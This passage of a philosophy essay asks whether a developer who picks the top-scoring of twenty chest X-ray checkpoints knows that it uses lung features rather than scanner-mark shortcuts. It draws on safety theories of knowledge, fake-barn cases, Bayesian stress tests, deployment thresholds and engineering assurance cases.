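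They recommend giving up the claim to reliability and settling for optimality, using a result of the philosopher Gerhard Schurz. The method combines the predictions of several candidates and gives more weight to those that have done better so far. With $m$ candidates and $n$ rounds of feedback, its success rate falls short of the best candidate's by at most

$$1.78\sqrt{\ln(m)/n}$$

whatever the environment does, provided that scores lie between 0 and 1 and errors count in a suitable (convex) way. For the 20 X-ray checkpoints and 2,000 patients, the shortfall is at most about 7 percentage points.

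The guarantee holds however different the two hospitals are. But it requires each patient's true diagnosis at the new hospital soon after the prediction, and the developer doesn't have those diagnoses before deployment. The guarantee is also only relative to the best candidate, so if all 20 relied on the marks, the combination would do about as badly as they did. A hospital that used the combination could rely more on the sound checkpoints as results came in, even if no one knew on the first day which ones were sound.

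## The view that the developer was merely lucky

On the day the new hospital starts using it, the X-ray developer's checkpoint relies on the lungs, just as the developer believes. The case for calling this luck is that very little would have had to change for the belief to be false:

1. The developer could easily have trained with 20 other seeds.
2. With many such sets of seeds, the top scorer would have relied on the scanner marks.
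3. That checkpoint would also have scored about 94% in validation.
4. The developer would have believed, on the same grounds, that it relied on sound features.
5. That belief would have been false.

If knowledge requires a safe belief, one that could not easily have been false, the developer does not know that the model uses sound features.

The example guarantees most of these steps, since a shortcut checkpoint would rank first about 40% of the time. The first step is easier to question, because some developers always use the same seeds, say 1 to 20, and for them using other seeds was perhaps never a real possibility. But the developer also chose the validation images at random, and a different selection would have changed both the images used to train the models and the images used to rank them. One more patient in the archive would also have altered the training runs, much as a new seed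 does. In any case, it would be odd if always using the same seeds could give the developer knowledge, since this habit provides no information about the model.

### Fake barns and thermometers

The argument resembles an example that Alvin Goldman published in 1976. A man driving through the countryside sees a barn in good light and believes it is a barn. He doesn't know that the area is full of barn façades, which look just like barns from the road, and that he is looking at the only real one. Many philosophers say he doesn't know it is a barn, because he could easily have looked at a façade and believed the same thing. The sound checkpoints are like real barns and the shortcut checkpoints are like façades, since the developer can't tell them apart on archive images.

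The barn case is a closer parallel than the stopped clock, whose reading has nothing to do with the time. The driver sees a barn shape because there is a barn in front of him, and the developer's checkpoint scores well because it relies on the patches. In both cases the evidence is connected to the fact in the normal way, but the driver could easily have been looking at a fake barn, and the developer could easily have ended up with an unsound model that scored just as well. Duncan Pritchard calls this environmental luck and holds that it too rules out knowledge. Someone who thinks that the driver *does* know it is a barn could consistently say that the developer knows the model is sound.

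Quite a few people think the driver in the fake-barn case does know that he sees a barn. Colaço, Buckwalter and colleagues (2014), in *Epistemic Intuitions in Fake-Barn Thought Experiments*, name William Lycan as a philosopher who rejects the usual verdict that the driver lacks knowledge, and they know of no study showing that most philosophers accept it. Gendler and Hawthorne (2005), in *The Real Guide to Fake Barns*, suggest that people may have had no stable inclination to deny the driver knowledge until certain philosophical traditions changed the concept.

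Colaço and colleagues also asked 234 people in New Jersey and New York about a version with houses. A tornado has destroyed most of the houses in an area, the townspeople have put up façades in their place, and a driver points out one of the surviving houses to his son. Participants rated whether he knew that he saw a house, from 0 ("doesn't know") to 6 ("knows"). Among the 169 who answered the comprehension questions correctly, the average was 4.11 if the driver had not yet passed any façades and 4.51 if he had passed many. When participants were asked instead about a cow he had seen, with no fake cows around, the averages were 5.05 and 5.19. The façades may have made people somewhat less willing to say he knew, but their average ratings were still closer to "knows" than to "doesn't know".

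Bergenholtz, Busch and Praëm (2021), in *Further Insights on Fake-Barn Cases and Intuition Variation*, gave nearly the same story to 395 people without a philosophy degree, and 65.8% said the driver knew. Adding a picture of the scene helped readers understand the story but did not significantly change the proportion who said he knew. People whose other answers suggested a subjective view of knowledge (roughly, that what people know depends on how things seem to them) were more likely to say he knew. This limits how far the surveys apply to the developer, because a hospital that asks whether the developer knows the model is sound isn't asking how things seem to the developer. Still, an argument about the developer that relied only on fake-barn cases would be weak.

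Another example, which Hirvelä (2019) adapts from Goldman in *Global Safety*, gives better support. Tom feels feverish and takes a thermometer at random from a box of thermometers that he has good reason to trust. It correctly reads 38.2 °C, but all the others in the box are broken and would have shown plausible, false readings. Hirvelä considers it clear that Tom doesn't know his temperature. This verdict seems harder to reject than the one about barns, perhaps because Tom picked at random the instrument his belief depends on.

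The parallel isn't exact. Only one thermometer works, while 12 of the 20 checkpoints are sound. Tom's belief is also about his temperature, so he is in the position of the radiologist who relies on a diagnosis. If Tom lacks knowledge, the radiologist may too, even with a sound checkpoint. But if Tom also believes that the thermometer in his hand works, that belief corresponds to the developer's. It is hard to see how he could know that the thermometer works when he would have believed the same of any other thermometer in the box.

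### What trust requires

Vandenburgh gives a reason to care whether a developer knows that a model uses sound features, even if the model works, though the argument is about the model's users. On this account, trusting an algorithm means treating its output as sufficient for belief. Many philosophers hold that a person should believe something, stop inquiring into it or act on it only if they know it. If so, an algorithm deserves trust only if its users are in a position to know that its outputs are correct. Since knowledge requires safety, the users' beliefs in those outputs must be safe.

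Vandenburgh supports the premise about inquiry and action with a well-known legal example. A bus has caused a crash, and the Blue Bus company runs 80% of the city's buses. The company is probably responsible, but most people think a court should not hold it liable on that basis alone. The court should look for evidence about this particular crash, such as a witness's testimony.

Whether an output supports a safe belief can depend on where people use the model. Vandenburgh imagines a Covid detector that mistakes SARS, a related disease, for Covid. Where SARS is very rare, this hardly matters. In a hospital with many SARS patients, even the detector's correct Covid diagnoses are unsafe, because the patient could easily have had SARS instead. Vandenburgh suggests that a possibility counts as nearby once its probability, given the model's output, passes some threshold.

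The same reasoning applies to the developer, with the training run in place of the patient. Just as the Covid patient could easily have been a SARS patient, the run could easily have produced a shortcut checkpoint. A top-scoring checkpoint has a 40% probability of being a shortcut one, which is surely above any sensible threshold. A developer who releases a model also typically stops asking whether it is sound and acts on the belief that it is.

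The extension does not follow from Vandenburgh's thesis. On a reading that keeps the model fixed, a radiologist's beliefs about patients can be safe even if the developer's belief about the model is not. The extension also needs the premise that a developer should release a model only if they know it is sound. Anyone who thinks a high enough probability is enough to justify acting will reject that premise, and probably Vandenburgh's original argument too.

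### A belief about this very checkpoint

So far the argument has compared the developer's actual belief with beliefs about other checkpoints. But safety, in its simplest form, concerns a single proposition, which must be true in nearby cases where the person believes it on the same grounds.

Suppose the developer points to the file and thinks, "This checkpoint relies on sound features." The belief is safe if it is true in every nearby case in which the developer holds it. Cases with other seeds don't count, because the developer would have pointed to a different file and believed a different proposition. In the cases that do count, the checkpoint has the same weights. The weights fix what it computes, so which parts of an image can change its answer is a mathematical fact that could not have been otherwise. Cloudy patches indicate pneumonia at the new hospital, and although this is not a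 mathematical fact, it could not *easily* have been otherwise. The belief is therefore safe. It would be just as safe if the developer had ignored the scores and picked a file by rolling a die.

Suppose the developer instead thinks, "The model that the pipeline returned relies on sound features." This belief is unsafe because it would often have been false with other seeds. The developer presumably also believes "This model relies on sound features" for the same reasons, and has never noticed a difference between the two beliefs. It would be absurd if the developer knew that the model was sound when pointing to it but not when describing it.

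The same problem arises in mathematics. In one of Hirvelä's examples, Paige works out 12 × 13 on a calculator that, unknown to her, is broken and produces answers at random. It happens to show 156. Her belief that 12 × 13 = 156 is trivially safe, because 12 × 13 could not equal anything else and so the belief could not have been false. Yet she surely doesn't know the answer. Roland and Cogburn, in *Anti-Luck Epistemologies and Necessary Truths*, describe a similar calculator that reports every number as prime. Its owner happens to enter 131,071, which is prime. They point out that philosophers have used such cases against the rival condition of sensitivity, and that safety handles them no better.

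The problem also arises outside mathematics. Hirvelä retells John Greco's case of Fred, who is color-blind, looks at a frog, and believes that it is green. All the frogs in the area are bound to be green because of their evolutionary history, and frogs from elsewhere could not easily have been there. Fred's belief could not easily have been false, but he can't tell green from other colors. A developer who always uses the same seeds is in a similar position. If nothing else about the training could easily have changed either, the developer's belief would be true in all nearby cases, but the developer still couldn't tell a sound model from a shortcut model.

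### Judging the method instead of the belief

Safety theorists respond by considering the other beliefs that the same method could have produced. Paige could not have been wrong in believing that 12 × 13 = 156, but the same calculator could easily have led her to believe that 12 × 13 = 146. This remedy has at least three versions, and each can explain what is wrong with the developer's belief about "this checkpoint", although none does so automatically.

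In Pritchard's later work, a belief is safe only if the person would not easily have formed *any* false belief on the same basis. If the developer's basis is "this checkpoint came top in validation", whichever checkpoint that is, then other seeds would often have led to a false belief, so the developer's belief is unsafe. But Pritchard sometimes describes the basis more narrowly. In a case about an extremely reliable clock that could have malfunctioned, he counts only situations in which the person reads the clock while it is working. A defender of the developer could similarly count only situations in which the developer relies on the record of a sound checkpoint, which would make the belief safe.

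Hirvelä objects that describing the basis this way would give Tom knowledge of his temperature, since the working thermometer would not easily have given him a false reading. The same objection applies to the developer. How narrowly to describe a method is the generality problem again, but here there is a fairly good reason to prefer the broad description. The developer chose the checkpoint for its score, and its soundness gave it no advantage, so a description that specifies a sound checkpoint includes a property that the developer's selection method could not detect.

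Timothy Williamson's version also counts nearby beliefs in close propositions that the person forms on a close basis. Hirvelä objects that Williamson doesn't explain what makes two propositions close. Perhaps they are close if the same sentence can express both. In Williamson's example, hunters watch a deer vanish behind a rock, and "The deer is behind the rock" expresses a different proposition at each moment. Hirvelä points out that this doesn't help with Paige, because "12 × 13 = 156" never expresses a falsehood. But it works well for the developer, because "This model relies on sound features" is true of twelve checkpoints and false of eight.

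Hirvelä's own proposal is that to know something, a person must not easily have been able to use the same "virtuous" method, meaning one that draws on a reliable ability, and reach a false answer to the question they were asking. The developer was presumably asking whether the model they were about to release was sound, and with other seeds they would often have answered yes about a model that was not.

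One objection is that the developer may have been asking only about this particular file. Hirvelä considers a similar objection, in which Sofia correctly identifies an apple in a bowl where the apples are real but all the other fruits are convincing plastic copies. If she wanted to know only whether there were any apples in the bowl, there is some reason to say that she knows. Hirvelä replies that what a person is asking depends partly on their practical interests, and that someone making a fruit salad wants to know about the fruit in general. Similarly, a hospital that orders a diagnostic tool wants it to work, whichever file it receives.

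Requiring a virtuous method doesn't help the developer either. Even if judging soundness by validation scores is a reliable ability, it could easily have misled the developer here. If it is not a reliable ability, then on Hirvelä's view the belief could not have been knowledge.

### Which nearby errors count?

In *A Dilemma for Globalized Safety*, Zhao argues that no rule about which other beliefs to count gets every case right. In the first of two cases, a man asks his friend Novak, who works for the British intelligence service MI6, whether MI6 keeps human brains alive in vats. Novak wrongly believes that it does and lies to protect the secret, so he accidentally tells the truth. The man believes him. Novak is reliable on every other topic. The man's belief is true by luck, yet Novak could not easily have given him a false belief about MI6. To call the man's belief unsafe, a safety theorist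 has to count some other error the man could easily have made, such as believing that Novak is sincere.

But counting that error creates a problem in the second case. Stella, a creationist, teaches her pupils evolutionary theory from well-researched notes because she thinks teachers should present what the evidence supports. The school requires her to say that she believes what she teaches. Her pupils surely know that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, even though they could easily have formed the false belief that Stella believes it. If this kind of error makes the man's belief unsafe, it should also make the pupils' belief about human evolution unsafe.

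The dilemma is a problem for a complete theory of safety, but it has little effect on the argument about the developer. Zhao's cases depend on whether to count an error about what the speaker believes, which is a different subject from the one in question. But the developer's nearby error is about whether the released model is sound, which is the question itself. Any rule that can explain why Paige doesn't know the answer will probably count the developer's error.

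When we judge whether someone was merely lucky to be right, we should often leave out errors about other subjects. Zhao discusses a case of Sven Bernecker's in which Mia asks a customer in a soccer bar about a game and learns that it was a tie. The customers are reliable about who won, but often wrong about the score. Mia knows that it was a tie, even though the customer could easily have told her a wrong score. Similarly, a developer who had properly established that a model relies on the lungs would still know this even if the same evidence could easily have misled them about the model's exact accuracy.

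Roland and Cogburn have a different objection. Suppose a calculator is broken, but a helpful demon makes sure it always displays the right answer. The owner could not easily have reached a false belief by using it, so the case satisfies even a condition on the whole method. Roland and Cogburn treat it as a case without knowledge. Pritchard also requires that a true belief result from the person's own reliable abilities, but they argue that this doesn't help, because the owner uses the same abilities with this calculator as with a working one. In *Pritchard's Epistemology and Necessary Truths* (2024), they argue that his more recent account, which replaces luck with risk, has the same problem.

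In the X-ray example, a colleague could play the demon's role. Suppose the colleague secretly tests every checkpoint on images from the new hospital and deletes the ones that rely on the marks. The developer is unaware of this and still goes by the validation score. The developer could no longer easily end up with a false belief, but it isn't obvious whether they *know* that the model is sound. People regularly rely on checks by colleagues, often without being aware of them, so some will be inclined to say that the developer knows. Others will say that only the colleague does.

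The objection shows at most that a safe belief may fall short of knowledge. The argument that the developer was lucky depends only on the converse, that an *unsafe* belief is never knowledge.

A case by Ram Neta and Guy Rohrbaugh, which Hirvelä also discusses, challenges that claim. Someone drinks a glass of pure water and believes it is pure. The person next to them has just won a lottery, but would have slipped a tasteless poison into the glass if their ticket had lost. Neta and Rohrbaugh say that the drinker knows the water is pure, though the belief could easily have been false. Williamson answers that the two situations differ too much for the poisoned glass to count against the belief's safety. Hirvelä counts it and concludes the belief is unsafe.

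If Neta and Rohrbaugh are right, a defender of the developer could say that the shortcut checkpoints are like the poison, a danger that never materialized. One reply is that in the X-ray example the danger did materialize, because eight shortcut checkpoints are on the developer's disk, like real façades beside the road. But their existence can't be the whole difference. A developer who trained only one model, and happened to get a sound one, would have no shortcut checkpoints. If only actual shortcut models ruled out knowledge, this developer would know that the model was sound, and would lose that knowledge by training 19 more.

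A better reply is that poisoning the water would have taken a chain of events, including a different lottery result and a malicious act, whereas changing the seed would have taken only a different number. Even someone who accepts Williamson's answer would therefore find the nearby error hard to dismiss. If the sound share is 60% and validation is the only evidence, it seems right that the developer doesn't know, though this still depends on a judgment about which situations are close enough to count.

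### Nineteen sound models in twenty

Suppose 19 of the pipeline's 20 tied checkpoints were sound. Choosing the top scorer would then produce a sound model 95% of the time. Would the developer know that the chosen model is sound?

Philosophers discuss this question in terms of the lottery problem, in which a belief can be extremely probable, and true, and still not seem to be knowledge. Someone who holds one ticket in a fair million-ticket lottery can be almost certain that it will lose. Yet many people hesitate to say that the holder *knows* this before the draw. A holder who did know would have no reason to keep the ticket.

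Safety offers an explanation. A situation in which the ticket wins differs from the actual one only in the number drawn, so it is very close, even if it was improbable. The same is true of the one seed in 20 that leads to a shortcut checkpoint. On Williamson's strict version of safety, that one seed rules out knowledge. Pritchard's version is more lenient, except about the very closest situations, and one that differs only in the seed seems about as close as any.

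Combining several such beliefs gives another reason to deny knowledge. Suppose 20 hospitals each have their own pipeline, with a sound share of 95%, and a developer who correctly believes that the chosen model is sound. If each developer knows this, then a regulator who learns it from them should be able to conclude, and so know, that all 20 models are sound. But the probability that all 20 would be sound was only $0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$, so the regulator would know something that, on the statistics, was more likely to be false than true.

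This strict view becomes harder to accept as the sound share rises further. Even if only one seed in a million leads to a shortcut model, that possibility is still nearby on this view, because only the seed's number would have to differ. So no validation record could give the developer knowledge unless the pipeline were practically incapable of producing a shortcut model. Some philosophers will accept this. Others could adopt Vandenburgh's threshold and say that a one-in-a-million possibility isn't nearby. But then the ticket holder's belief is also safe, and safety no longer explains why we hesitate to say that they know.

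The Blue Bus case suggests that the *kind* of evidence also matters. A sound share of 95% is a fact about the pipeline, just as the 80% is a fact about the city's buses. The share would still be 95% if the developer had chosen the checkpoint that relied on the marks.

If all 20 checkpoints are sound, whether the developer's belief is safe depends on why they are sound. A pipeline that produces sound checkpoints 90% of the time in the long run will produce 20 in a row about 12% of the time. A developer who picks any of those 20 will have a true belief that the checkpoint is sound, but the belief is unsafe because another set of seeds could easily have led to a false one.

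If the pipeline could not easily produce a shortcut model, however, as at the hospital that assigns patients to its scanners at random, the developer's belief is safe even though it rests only on the validation score. Whether it is also knowledge depends on whether externalists or internalists are right.

### A lucky draw and a lucky belief

The fact that a pipeline sometimes returns shortcut models does not by itself prevent a developer from knowing that a particular model is sound. Pritchard distinguishes between kinds of luck, and one of them, evidential luck, is compatible with knowledge. The bank teller who saw the robber's face when the mask slipped had this kind of luck, because she was lucky only in getting the evidence.

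A defender of the developer could use the same distinction to argue that getting a sound checkpoint may have been like seeing the robber's face, good luck that gave the developer something to know about. Hirvelä considers a similar defense of Tom, that he was merely lucky in his evidence, and replies that even if he was, this doesn't rule out other, more harmful luck.

If a different person had been behind the mask, the teller would have seen a different face and formed a different belief. The developer, however, would have seen much the same validation score after drawing a shortcut checkpoint, and so would have formed much the same belief. The developer was lucky to draw a checkpoint that uses sound features, and because the evidence could not have revealed a bad draw, it was also luck that the belief was true.

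A test before release can keep the developer's belief that the checkpoint is sound from being correct only by luck, even if drawing a sound checkpoint was luck. Suppose the developer tries the checkpoint on 50 diagnosed images from the new hospital, ten of them from patients with pneumonia. A sound checkpoint should get about 47 right. One that relies on the marks would report pneumonia for all 50 and get only ten right. The developer's checkpoint passes, and the developer concludes that it is sound.

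The draw was as lucky as before, because the pipeline still had a 40% chance of returning a shortcut model. But if it had returned one, the test would have exposed it, and the developer would not have falsely believed that it was sound. It doesn't matter if the developer could easily have skipped the test, because that would be luck in having the evidence, like the teller's.

The result depends on the test being one that a shortcut model would have failed. If one shortcut checkpoint in 20 could pass, and every sound one did, then among checkpoints that pass, the fraction relying on shortcuts would be

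$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.05}{0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.05} \approx 0.03$$

This is less than the 5% from the pipeline with 19 sound models in 20, but the lottery problem returns if another seed could easily have produced one of the shortcut checkpoints that pass. Whether the developer knows therefore depends heavily on how well real tests separate sound models from shortcut models, and on how well they cover shortcuts that nobody has thought of.

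Developers can also remove the luck from the draw itself. Suppose the X-ray developer blacks out the corners of every image before training, so that no checkpoint can learn to use the marks. If the images contain no other shortcuts, every seed will lead to a sound checkpoint, including the top scorer. The developer then doesn't need a test to detect a bad draw, because the pipeline can't easily produce one.

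Luck may still have led the developer to black out the corners. Perhaps the developer did so only because a colleague happened to mention the scanners. If the remark gave the developer good reason to think that the marks were the only shortcut, this is evidential luck again, and the developer can know that the model is sound. If the developer instead blacked out the corners only to make the images look tidier, the draw is equally safe, but the developer does not know why.

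## The view that graded confidence matters and knowledge does not

Someone has to decide whether to release the X-ray checkpoint, whether or not its developer knows that it is sound. On a third view, that decision requires only a well-founded probability that the model relies on sound features and a rule for how high the probability must be, so a developer who has both does not need to resolve the philosophical debate about fake barns.

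Hawthorne and Stanley, in *Knowledge and Action* (2008), describe and argue against a standard picture of rational action. On this picture, a rational person picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its possible results, weighted by how likely the person thinks each one is. Knowledge doesn't enter the calculation. Someone may know something without being confident enough to act on it, or be confident enough to act on something they don't know.

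Papineau (2021), in *The disvalue of knowledge*, goes further and calls the concept of knowledge a relic that does harm, for example by distorting how criminal courts use statistics. Someone who agrees could treat our reluctance to hold the Blue Bus company liable on an 80% chance as a bias to correct, and so not rely on it to judge what the developer lacks. It is also unclear what knowledge would add for patients, who get the same diagnoses from a sound checkpoint whether its developer knew it was sound or guessed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge* describes the more general "swamping problem": a true belief seems no better for having come from a reliable process, just as a good cup of coffee is no better for having come from a reliable machine.

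### From a tied score to a probability

If the developer knows that the pipeline's sound share is 60%, the probability that the top scorer is sound starts at 0.6. Bayes's rule then gives the effect of any new evidence $E$:

$$\frac{P(\text{sound} \mid E)}{P(\text{shortcut} \mid E)} = \frac{P(\text{sound})}{P(\text{shortcut})} \times \frac{P(E \mid \text{sound})}{P(E \mid \text{shortcut})}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. A probability of 0.6 corresponds to odds of 1.5. Sound and shortcut checkpoints are equally likely to score 94.2% in validation, so the likelihood ratio of that score is 1 and the odds stay at 1.5.

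A stress test is an evaluation on inputs designed to make models with different features behave differently. Suppose a third hospital lends the developer a small set of diagnosed films, some of which show only the patches or only the marks. Sound checkpoints pass a test on these films 95% of the time and shortcut checkpoints 30%. A pass has a likelihood ratio of $0.95/0.30 \approx 3.17$, which raises the odds to 4.75 and the probability to about 0.83. A fail would have lowered the probability to about 0.10.

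The developer then gets films from a fourth hospital, where the pass rates are the same. The two tests are independent if, among sound checkpoints and among shortcut ones, passing one does not change the chance of passing the other. If so, a second pass raises the odds to about 15 to 1 and the probability to about 0.94.

Running the same films from the third hospital again would leave the probability at 0.83. Every checkpoint that passed the first time would pass again, whatever it relies on, so the likelihood ratio is 1. New films from that hospital might also add little, because a shortcut checkpoint that passed because of the hospital's routine would probably pass again. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) describes a similar problem in groups of AI agents that vote on a decision, where three models from different families count as a single source if they all read the same corrupted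 data stream.

### When to deploy

Let $G$ be the gain from deploying a sound model, $L$ the loss from deploying one that relies on a shortcut, and zero the value of deploying nothing. Deployment has positive expected value when $pG > (1-p)L$, that is, when

$$p > \frac{L}{L+G}$$

If a bad deployment loses nine times what a good one gains, the confidence threshold for release is 0.9. After one passed test, the developer should hold the checkpoint back, because releasing it has an expected value of about $-0.7G$, where $G$ is the gain from a good deployment. After two passed tests, the expected value of release is about $+0.4G$.

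The developer can use the same arithmetic to work out what the second test is worth before running it. There is a 78% chance that the checkpoint is sound and will pass, and a 5% chance that it relies on the marks and will pass anyway. In all other cases the developer won't release it. The plan is therefore worth about $0.785G - 9 \times 0.052G \approx 0.3G$, and the test is worth running if it costs less than that. This is an advantage of the graded view, because the comment "You don't know yet", though fair after the first test, wouldn't have helped the developer decide how much to spend on finding out more.

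All of this started from a sound share of 60%, which the example stipulates. A real developer who could sort the 20 checkpoints would simply ship one of the twelve sound ones and have no use for the share. One who can't sort them has to estimate it, and the estimate matters a lot:

| Sound share | After validation only | After one passed test | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.71 |
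| 40% | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

Two passes clear the 0.9 threshold only if the share is above about 47%, and one pass only if it is above about 74%.

Suppose somebody sorted 20 checkpoints from a very similar pipeline and found that 12 were sound. A 95% confidence interval for that pipeline's long-run share of sound models would be roughly 39% to 78%, so the probability that a model is sound after passing two tests could be anywhere from 0.86 to 0.97. A Bayesian can reply that a decision about one model depends only on the average of the plausible shares, which is still close to 0.6.

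That's correct, but a developer with no such data has to assume an average. One who considers every share equally likely starts at 0.5 and reaches 0.91 after two tests. One who suspects that shortcuts are common starts at 0.3 and reaches 0.81. Both have seen the same results and calculated correctly, but only the first releases the model. The pass rates are estimates too. If shortcut checkpoints in fact pass each test half the time, two passes raise confidence from 0.6 to only 0.84. Most of the difficulty in the graded view is in determining whether confidence is well-founded.

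### Does acting on a belief require knowing it?

A knowledge norm is a rule that permits something only to a person who knows a relevant proposition (*Knowledge Norms*, Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Hawthorne and Stanley propose one for action. When a choice depends on whether $p$ is true, it is appropriate to treat $p$ as a reason for acting if and only if one knows that $p$. Littlejohn points out in *Must We Act Only on What We Know?* that the controversial part is the claim that knowledge is required.

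They support the norm by pointing to how people ordinarily judge one another. If the checkpoint had failed, the hospital might well have complained, "You didn't *know* it was looking at the lungs." The complaint would be fair even if the checkpoint had happened to work. But the graded view can also explain the complaint, since a developer who relied on validation alone released a model with 0.6 confidence when the stakes required 0.9.

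In 2007, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objected to the norm on the grounds that people often have to act without knowing which option is best. In his view, all they can reasonably do is choose one with a good chance of success and fairly small downsides, and nobody should blame them if it turns out badly.

Hawthorne and Stanley allow for such cases. They hold that when a person acts on a partial belief, the proper reason is a probability, and the person has to know what that probability is, given everything else they know. The developer may not reason "the checkpoint is sound, so we'll release it", but may reason "it is 94% likely to be sound, and 90% is enough" if they know the 94% figure. That figure depends on the share of models that are sound and on two pass rates, and the two developers who started from shares of 0.5 and 0.3 can hardly both have known their results.

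So the decision still depends on knowledge, now about the pipeline and the tests. A defender of the graded view will say that the inputs need only be reasonable estimates, because a person who had to know every input could hardly ever act. That seems to me only partly right. Both sides should agree that applying Bayes's rule to an unsupported estimate does not justify it.

Hawthorne and Stanley also claim, according to Fantl and McGrath's critical study of their two books, that how bad it would be to be wrong can affect whether a person knows something. If so, the same evidence might let a developer know that a checkpoint is sound when it only sorts films for a teaching collection, but not when it is released as a diagnostic tool. The standard for knowledge would then be closer to the threshold rule, since both become harder to meet as the loss $L$ grows. This raises the question of what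 the word "know" adds once the threshold is in place.

### Improbable errors and errors that could easily happen

One answer is that a probability doesn't measure how easily an error could have occurred. *The Epistemic Risk of Risk* (Assa, 2026) develops this idea for financial and other institutions. An institution has "assurance-grade" knowledge of a claim only if the claim holds in every situation that is relevant under its standard of evidence. If a claim is true in nine of ten equally likely situations, its probability is 0.9. But if the tenth situation is relevant, the institution doesn't know the claim and shouldn't certify it. Assa calls such claims "likely but fragile" and thinks they deserve the most attention because their high probability is falsely reassuring.

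After the model passes two tests, the developer's belief is probably true but could easily have been false. About four training runs in 100, differing from the actual run only in the seed, would produce a checkpoint that relies on the shortcut and passes both tests. A colleague who blacked out the corners of the images before training is also 94% confident, but doubts for a different reason: the archive may contain some other shortcut, which every checkpoint would learn. In fact the archive contains no other shortcut and could not easily have contained one, so the colleague's belief is safe.

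The threshold rule treats the developer and the colleague alike, which seems correct for a single release. But suppose 20 hospitals each train and release a checkpoint. With the developer's method, there is about a 72% chance that at least one hospital gets a shortcut model, but many are very unlikely to. With the colleague's method, there is a 94% chance that no hospital gets one and a 6% chance that all 20 do. If the developer gets a shortcut model, training with another seed might fix the problem, whereas the colleague would need to study the archive.

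These differences matter, and a single figure of 0.94 leaves them out, but a fuller set of probabilities can include them. The two cases differ in how likely the hospitals are to fail together, and in how likely a retrained model is to be sound if the present one isn't. Assa also regards probability and modal status (whether a claim holds across the relevant situations) as complementary.

Assa's standard for certification also has a drawback. If every seed counts as relevant, no number of passed tests is enough as long as some shortcut checkpoint could pass them all, which is the lottery problem again. Assa acknowledges that an institution has to choose how wide a range of situations to consider. An institution that lacks assurance-grade knowledge may still act on a "working commitment", as when a bank supervisor demands larger reserves against a crisis that hasn't happened. But that is a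 precaution, and the developer's equivalent would be to act as though the checkpoint might rely on a shortcut, which is a reason to monitor it or hold it back.

### What higher stakes demand

Philosophers of science use the term *inductive risk* for the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that how much evidence is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. The same is true under the threshold rule. If the harm from a bad deployment were 99 times the benefit of a good one, the threshold would be 0.99, and the developer would need four independent passes instead of two.

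Sullivan argues in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* that higher stakes also call for more evidence of particular kinds. The paper compares two image classifiers built in roughly the same way. One detects melanoma from photographs of moles. The other predicts sexual orientation from photographs of faces, and its makers took its accuracy as support for a hormonal theory of sexual orientation. Doctors already had good evidence that a mole's appearance indicates cancer. The link between facial structure and sexual orientation is scientifically controversial, and wrongly accepting it could do great harm, given the history of physiognomy and the discrimination gay people face.

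Sullivan concludes that the face classifier needs more outside evidence that the patterns it uses are connected to what it is supposed to detect. It also needs a stricter check on which patterns it uses. Researchers applied saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that contributed most to an output, and found that the classifier relied heavily on makeup and hairstyle, which are shortcuts for a theory about facial structure.

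Sullivan sets deployment aside and asks whether such models help to explain the world, but the argument also applies fairly well to deployment. A Bayesian can treat inspecting the model's internals as one more test with its own likelihood ratio, but someone then has to establish how often the inspection method is wrong, which matters more when the stakes are high.

Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists need not accept hypotheses at all. They can report probabilities and let whoever has to act weigh the stakes. The developer could likewise report a confidence of 0.94 and let the hospital set the threshold. Rudner had already answered that settling on a probability means accepting the hypothesis that it is the right one. That answer has some force when the developer has had to guess the share of models that use sound features.

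### Assurance 2.0

Engineers who certify aircraft and nuclear systems have to justify similar beliefs. They often do so with an assurance case, a structured argument that leads from evidence to a claim such as "this system is safe for this use". Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, set out stricter rules for these arguments. Each step of reasoning should be deductive, so that if the supporting claims are true, the claim above them must be true as well. Evidence must also discriminate between a claim and its negation. One measure of its weight, which I. J. Good developed from wartime codebreaking with Alan Turing, is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio:

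$$\log \frac{P(E \mid C)}{P(E \mid \neg C)}$$

The validation score has a weight of $\log 1 = 0$ as evidence that the checkpoint is sound. Bloomfield and Rushby give a similar example, where engineers checked a test oracle (the means of judging whether a test succeeded) against the previous version of a system. If the requirements have since changed, the check may have no value as evidence, even if the oracle did well.

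Rushby (2020), in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*, requires the argument as a whole to be *indefeasible*, which means that its makers have dealt with every doubt they identified and that no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. He takes the criterion from philosophers who tried to repair the traditional account of knowledge after Gettier. Rushby suggests that an engineer reviewing Russell's stopped-clock case would criticize the justification for ignoring the possibility of a faulty clock. But he doesn't try to define knowledge. He holds that only the omniscient know what is true, so engineers should aim for well-justified belief and needn't worry about badly justified beliefs that turn out true.

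One objection is that nobody can rule out doubts they haven't thought of. Rushby replies by making completeness an explicit claim, with its own evidence about how people searched for hazards and how well that method has worked before. This doesn't remove the uncertainty, but it lets reviewers challenge the claim and its evidence.

Rushby also separates "graduated" doubts, which more of the same evidence can reduce, from "noetic" ones, which undermine the evidence altogether. A small validation set raises a graduated doubt. The marks and the patches always appear together in the archive, which raises a noetic doubt that a larger archive would not reduce.

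*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) presents probabilities as a supplement to logical assessment. Assessors first examine the argument's logic and look for doubts, and only then estimate how confident they are. This order prevents strong evidence on some points from hiding a gap on another. If assessors have 95% confidence in nineteen supporting claims and 5% in one, the average is just over 90%, but they would have rejected the argument before calculating it.

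The numbers can then show how much depends on the argument's being right. If $P_{ok}$ is the probability that it is, the overall risk is

$$R = P_{ok} R_{ok} + (1 - P_{ok}) R_{\neg ok}$$

At the new hospital, where one patient in five is ill, a sound checkpoint misdiagnoses 6% of patients and a shortcut checkpoint misdiagnoses 80%. With $P_{ok} = 0.94$, the expected error rate is about 10.4%, and nearly half of it comes from the 6% chance that the checkpoint relies on the marks.

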